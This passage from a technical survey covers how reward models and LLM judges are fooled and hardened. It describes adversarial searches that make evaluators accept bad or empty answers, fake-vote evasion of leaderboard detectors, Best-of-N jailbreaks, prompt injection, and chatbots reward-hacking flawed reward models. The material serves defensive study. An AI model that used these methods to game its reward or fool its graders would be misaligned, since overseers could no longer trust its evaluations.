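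Fake votes can even make the intervals narrower, because the calculation counts them as extra evidence. Detecting them requires information that the fitted scores don't contain, such as which accounts cast the votes and whether those accounts vote differently from other users. Even this information may not be enough, since an attacker in the 2025 simulations could easily avoid a detector trained on normal voting patterns by following the public ranking when voting on other models.

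## What makes an evaluator harder to fool, and how should that be tested?

Training an evaluator on successful attacks makes similar attacks much harder, usually with little loss of ordinary accuracy. It protects less against other kinds of attack, and some searches for attacks still succeed almost every time. Many published robustness figures come from tests that are too easy or that rely on an unreliable judge.

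### Training on successful attacks

Bukharin and colleagues trained the reward model on responses that their attacking model, Adv-RM, found. They paired each one with an ordinary response to the same prompt, which the reward model had scored above average, and labelled the ordinary response as better. This needed no human labelling, because almost all the responses that the attack finds are bad.

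They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. They then train a new attacker against it and repeat the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer works.

Chatbots trained with the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. Their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main gain was stability. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The whole process, including chatbot training, took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

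Using many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting chatbot worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to the attack's responses because they are too similar to one another. This is also a reason to be cautious about the two-round result, which shows only that this search stopped finding errors.

Zhao and colleagues used a simpler method against empty replies such as "Solution", which many LLM judges mark as correct. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers, had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each answer. These sentences usually just restate the task, so the researchers labelled them all as wrong. They then added them to the original set and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on it, which they called Master reward models.

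| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for any reply and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Same model, fine-tuned on the 160,000 answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master reward model 7B (180,000 answers) | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Master reward model 32B (180,000 answers) | 0.8% | 5.4% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, and the extra 20,000 examples removed most of the remaining errors. The extra examples did little harm to ordinary judgement. The 7B model's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.90 with them and 0.91 without.

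None of the ten test replies appeared in the training data, and a blank space or a colon looks nothing like a first sentence, so the training generalised. But the replies were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who searches for new ones. Zhao and colleagues leave it to future research to study phrases that come late in a solution, such as claims to have checked the work.

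### Training for equal scores on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues, who built reWordBench, trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase nearly the same score. If people gave response y a score of s, and ỹ is a paraphrase of y, training minimises the average of

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

where R is the reward model's score, x is the prompt and α is usually 10. Suppose people gave a response 4 points, and the model gives it 3.9 and its paraphrase 3.4. The first term is 0.01 and the second is 2.5, so training mostly works on closing the gap between the two versions. A model that gave every response the same score would make the second term zero, so a very large α could make the model worse at telling good responses from bad ones.

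The table compares this model with one trained in the usual way.

| RewardBench category | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on transformed pairs | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 |

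The paper highlights that the drop in accuracy from original to transformed pairs shrank by about half on hard chat. But more than half of that change came from lower accuracy on the original pairs, which fell by 4.2 points, while accuracy on the transformed pairs rose by 3.6 points. In the safety category, the drop shrank even though the new model was less accurate on both kinds of pair. The size of the drop is therefore a poor measure of robustness by itself.

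Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on the transformed pairs is the better guide to quality, because models can overfit to quirks of the original benchmark. By that measure, the training helped in three of the four categories. It also helped with transformations it hadn't covered. On hard chat, transformations other than paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 8.9 points after the training, compared with 17.1 before, although the drop under paraphrasing barely changed.

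When the researchers used the new reward model to select a chatbot's responses or to train the chatbot, an LLM judge preferred the results to those from the ordinary reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. That judge, Llama 3 70B, had also written the training paraphrases, so it wasn't fully independent.

### Which defences carry over to new attacks

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tests whether training against one attack protects against others. It covers reward models, retrievers (which find search results) and rerankers (which order them).

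Most of the training methods edit a text and penalise the model if its score rises. The penalty is the square of the increase, so an edit that raises a score from 1.8 to 2.3 gives a penalty of 0.25. There is no penalty if the score falls. Another method, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the vectors that represent the tokens instead of the tokens themselves.

One test of reward models used 100 prompts, each with three rejected responses, on which every model ranked the responses correctly. A search tried 256 edited versions of a rejected response at each step, for up to 512 steps, and succeeded if any version outscored the chosen response. A separate test inserted random unrelated sentences into chosen responses and counted any rise in the score as a success.

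The table shows attack success rates against a 3-billion-parameter reward model. None of the training methods used the plausible word swaps, in which a separate language model generates replacement words that fit the context.

| Training | Typos and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
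| Typos and word edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% | 63.3% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| All except paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

The combined training lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.4 points. It raised the average score on search benchmarks by 0.7 points for retrievers and 0.9 points for rerankers. But it reduced the success rate of the unfamiliar attack only from 99.3% to 97.0%, though it increased the average number of steps the attack needed from 49 to 83.

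The test assumes that a rejected response stays worse than the chosen one however much the search edits it. This is safe for typos, but a series of plausible word swaps could occasionally correct a mistake in the rejected response, so some of the 97% may not be errors by the reward model.

Training against edits gave little reliable protection against inserted text. Training a reranker on typos raised the success rate of inserted-sentence attacks from 21.1% to 23.0%. Reward models were better protected in the other direction, since training on inserted sentences helped more against typos than PGD training did.

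Paraphrase training did much worse here than in reWordBench. Differences in training data and method may explain part of this, but the tests also differ. reWordBench applies fixed changes regardless of the score, while this search keeps whichever edits raise it. A model can learn to score more consistently under ordinary rewording and still have errors that a search will find.

Larger models weren't consistently more robust. Among three sizes of Skywork's second-generation reward models, attacks that inserted sentences worked better on the larger ones, but the middle size was generally the hardest to fool.

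Tamber and colleagues also trained chatbots using the hardened reward models. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, a chatbot trained using the reward model from the combined method's medium setting beat one trained using a standard reward model by 46% to 43% or 46% to 40%, depending on the penalty for drifting from the original model. The differences are statistically significant but small. The chatbots trained using hardened reward models also drifted less, which suggests that they exploited fewer of the reward model's errors.

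### When several evaluators vote

Using several evaluators helps if an attack that fools one doesn't fool the others. Bukharin and colleagues measured how well disagreement between two reward models predicts a bad response. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.70 for responses produced by the attack, so more disagreement usually meant lower quality, but it was only −0.05 for ordinary responses. Penalising disagreement throughout training would therefore mostly add noise until the chatbot began to produce strange text. They cite earlier work in which such ensembles slowed reward hacking but didn't prevent it.

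In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) tested committees of LLM judges that decide by majority vote. The attack was an evolutionary search that combined small edits with paraphrasing. It counted as successful if it moved a grade by at least two points or reversed a comparison.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (Gemma 3 4B alone) | 73.8% |
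| Content moderation | 67.5% |
| Filter for instructions | 63.7% |
| Check for improbable text | 58.4% |
| Filters and checks combined | 42.1% |
| Committee of 3 models | 39.4% |
| Committee of 5 models | 26.8% |
| Committee of 7 models | 19.3% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about six or seven points. Gemma 3 4B was the most vulnerable of the five judges tested. The same attack succeeded against Claude 3 Opus 42.9% of the time, so a committee of three did about as well as the best single judge, while the committee of seven did clearly better.

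Majority voting alone doesn't explain why the attack succeeded only 26.8% of the time against the committee. Its success rate against the five individual judges averaged 58.6%. If five judges each failed that often, independently of one another, a majority would fail 66% of the time. For a majority to fail only 26.8% of the time, each judge would have to fail only about 37% of the time. Maloyan attributes the gain to differences between model families and reports that committees from a single family gain much less.

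The gain from using a committee of judges could shrink if an attacker optimised against the whole committee. Text tuned to fool one judge often fails on another, but an attacker who can see the committee's final verdict can search for text that fools most of its members.

Correlated errors also limit how much a committee helps when there is no attacker. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single judge outperformed the panel, because majority voting diluted its verdicts with redundant, weaker ones. Under a standard formula, if the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the average of their scores is only as reliable as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are therefore equivalent to about two independent ones.

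*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 cases where a decision model called Jev confidently contradicted the label. The median verdict of three LLM judges was the same wrong answer in 82 of them. Some labels may themselves be wrong, since so many models disagreed with them. Even so, no jury in the study clearly beat its best member.

### Protecting the weights

A signed checksum lets users detect changes to an evaluator's weights. The publisher runs the weights file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which converts it to a 256-bit code. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. The publisher signs the code with a private key. A user recomputes the code from the downloaded file and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

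Signing the scorer's file stops someone else from altering it on the way to the user. But a valid signature proves who released the file, not how the scorer behaves, so it doesn't help against a dishonest publisher or poisoned training data.

The check also has to cover the weights while the evaluator is running. Rowhammer flips bits in memory after the program has loaded the file, so a check at download will miss the changes. An operator can recompute the code from the weights in memory at regular intervals, but the evaluator may give wrong scores between checks.

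Checksums can still limit a dishonest publisher. If a benchmark operator records the scorer's checksum before generating the images, and uses secret prompts or random seeds, the publisher can't fit the weights to those images. Shuffling a known log is a weaker version of this. Neither method stops a backdoor, because the attacker can put the trigger in new outputs.

### Budgets and adapted attacks

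An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. Tamber and colleagues compared an ordinary retriever with one trained against typos, using two search budgets. The smaller budget allowed each attack to score up to about 8,000 edited texts, and the larger about 131,000. The defence looked much more effective under the smaller budget because many attacks on the typo-trained retriever needed a longer search to succeed. A fair report would therefore give the success rate at several budgets.

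Large tests take a lot of computing time, which makes small ones tempting. Running the gradient-guided attack on one 3-billion-parameter reward model took about 24 hours on one GPU. Training that model with the combined method took about nine hours on four GPUs.

A test should also let the attacker adapt to the defence. Bukharin and colleagues do this by training a new attacker against each new reward model. Replaying old attacks makes the test easier to pass, because a defence may block them without stopping new versions.

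The test also needs a random control that matches the attack in kind, size and number of tries. It should use only answers that the evaluator judged correctly beforehand, as Tamber and colleagues did.

### Testing for ordinary weaknesses

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for whether a fixed kind of change systematically makes a reward model less confident in the better response. Confidence here is the Bradley-Terry probability that the better response wins.

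The test works as follows:

1. Calculate the reward model's confidence for each pair of responses before and after the change, and record the difference.
2. Divide the average difference by its standard error to get a test statistic, t.
3. Randomly reverse the signs of the differences many times and recalculate t each time. If the change had no systematic effect, a loss of confidence would be as likely as an equal gain.
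4. If c of B random reversals give a value at least as large as the original t, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1).

For example, if confidence fell on all eight pairs in a small test, only one of the 256 possible sign patterns would give a result that large, so the p-value would be about 0.004.

Testing many models and changes creates false alarms. Testing 26 reward models on ten changes each takes 260 tests, and a 5% threshold would produce about 13 false alarms if no change had any effect. Zang and colleagues adjust the thresholds to limit the expected share of false alarms among the reported weaknesses.

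On chat data, 22 of the 26 reward models lost confidence significantly under at least one change. The changes included adding typos and irrelevant links to the prompt, and using synonyms, new formatting and translation in the responses. Translating the responses affected the most models. According to the paper's text, 21 models failed on both prompt changes and response changes, but its table shows 15.

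The reported effect size is the average loss of confidence divided by the standard deviation of the differences. It measures how consistent the loss is more than how much harm it does. If the loss averaged 0.01 across pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.005, the effect size would be 2, which is very large, but the model might still rank every pair correctly.

The researchers then trained chatbots with five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, once in clean conditions and once with the changes added. Chatbots trained with higher-risk models tended to do worse in the changed conditions (rank correlation −0.881). But choosing two extreme groups inflates this figure. If every low-risk model did better than every high-risk one, the correlation would average about −0.76 even if risk were unrelated to results within each group.

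A model can do well on this test and still be vulnerable to an attacker. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was one of the four models with no significant weakness on the chat data, but Bukharin and colleagues' attack fooled it almost every time.

### When the judge of the attack is wrong

The gold score has to stay accurate on the outputs that attacks produce, which can look very different from ordinary ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked this for safety judges, which decide whether a chatbot's response is harmful. The researchers tried five methods of getting harmful responses from four chatbots and collected 6,642 human labels for the results.

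On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges often did little better than guessing. For responses from Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

The sample was harder than average because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. The results therefore don't show that safety judges are useless in general, but flagged responses determine an attack's reported success rate.

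Attacks that make many tries benefit most from a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, an attacker who collects 100 harmless responses has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success. Best-of-N, one of the methods tested, makes up to 10,000 tries per request.

The researchers corrected each success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also found harmful. Suppose one attack has an 80% success rate before correction and the judge's precision is 40%, while another has a 60% success rate and the precision is 70%. The corrected rates are 32% and 42%, so the order reverses. In one of the paper's comparisons, best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

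Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because for several kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. The study recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request before concluding that an attack worked.

The same problem affects tests of reward models. For example, people and Llama 3 405B disagreed about the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B. A test that uses an LLM judge as its gold score should therefore check some of the judge's verdicts against human ones, separately for each attack and each defence.

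### Are there any guarantees?

A certified guarantee is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a verdict. Such a proof is easy for a linear scorer. If one output scores 0.3 points higher than another and the weight vector has length 1, changing one output's vector by less than 0.3 cannot reverse their order. If the scorer reads embeddings, the guarantee covers only changes to the embedding, and a tiny change to the picture might move the embedding well past that limit.

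For text, an operator could in principle check every possible edit. A 400-token response with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 20 million versions with one token replaced, which a fast evaluator could score. With two tokens replaced, there are about 200 trillion versions, which is too many to score.

None of the trained defences described here has a guarantee of this kind. Maloyan proves that a judge's vulnerability to small, local changes can't exceed 1 minus its robustness, where robustness is the expected probability that such changes leave its decision the same. But testing a judge with particular attacks gives only an upper limit on that robustness, because an untested attack might work better. The theorem also doesn't cover prompt injections, which can add any amount of text.

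*RoPoLL* (2026) considers panels in which some judges may fail in any way, including by giving deliberately false scores. It shows that no method of combining the scores can be reliable in general once a majority of the judges are corrupted. Below that limit, the median offers some protection. If four honest judges give 3, 4, 4 and 5 and three corrupted ones give 10, the mean is 6.6 but the median is 5, which is within the honest range. If a fourth corrupted judge replaces an honest one and also gives 10, the median becomes 10. A single text that fools four of the seven judges can have the same effect.
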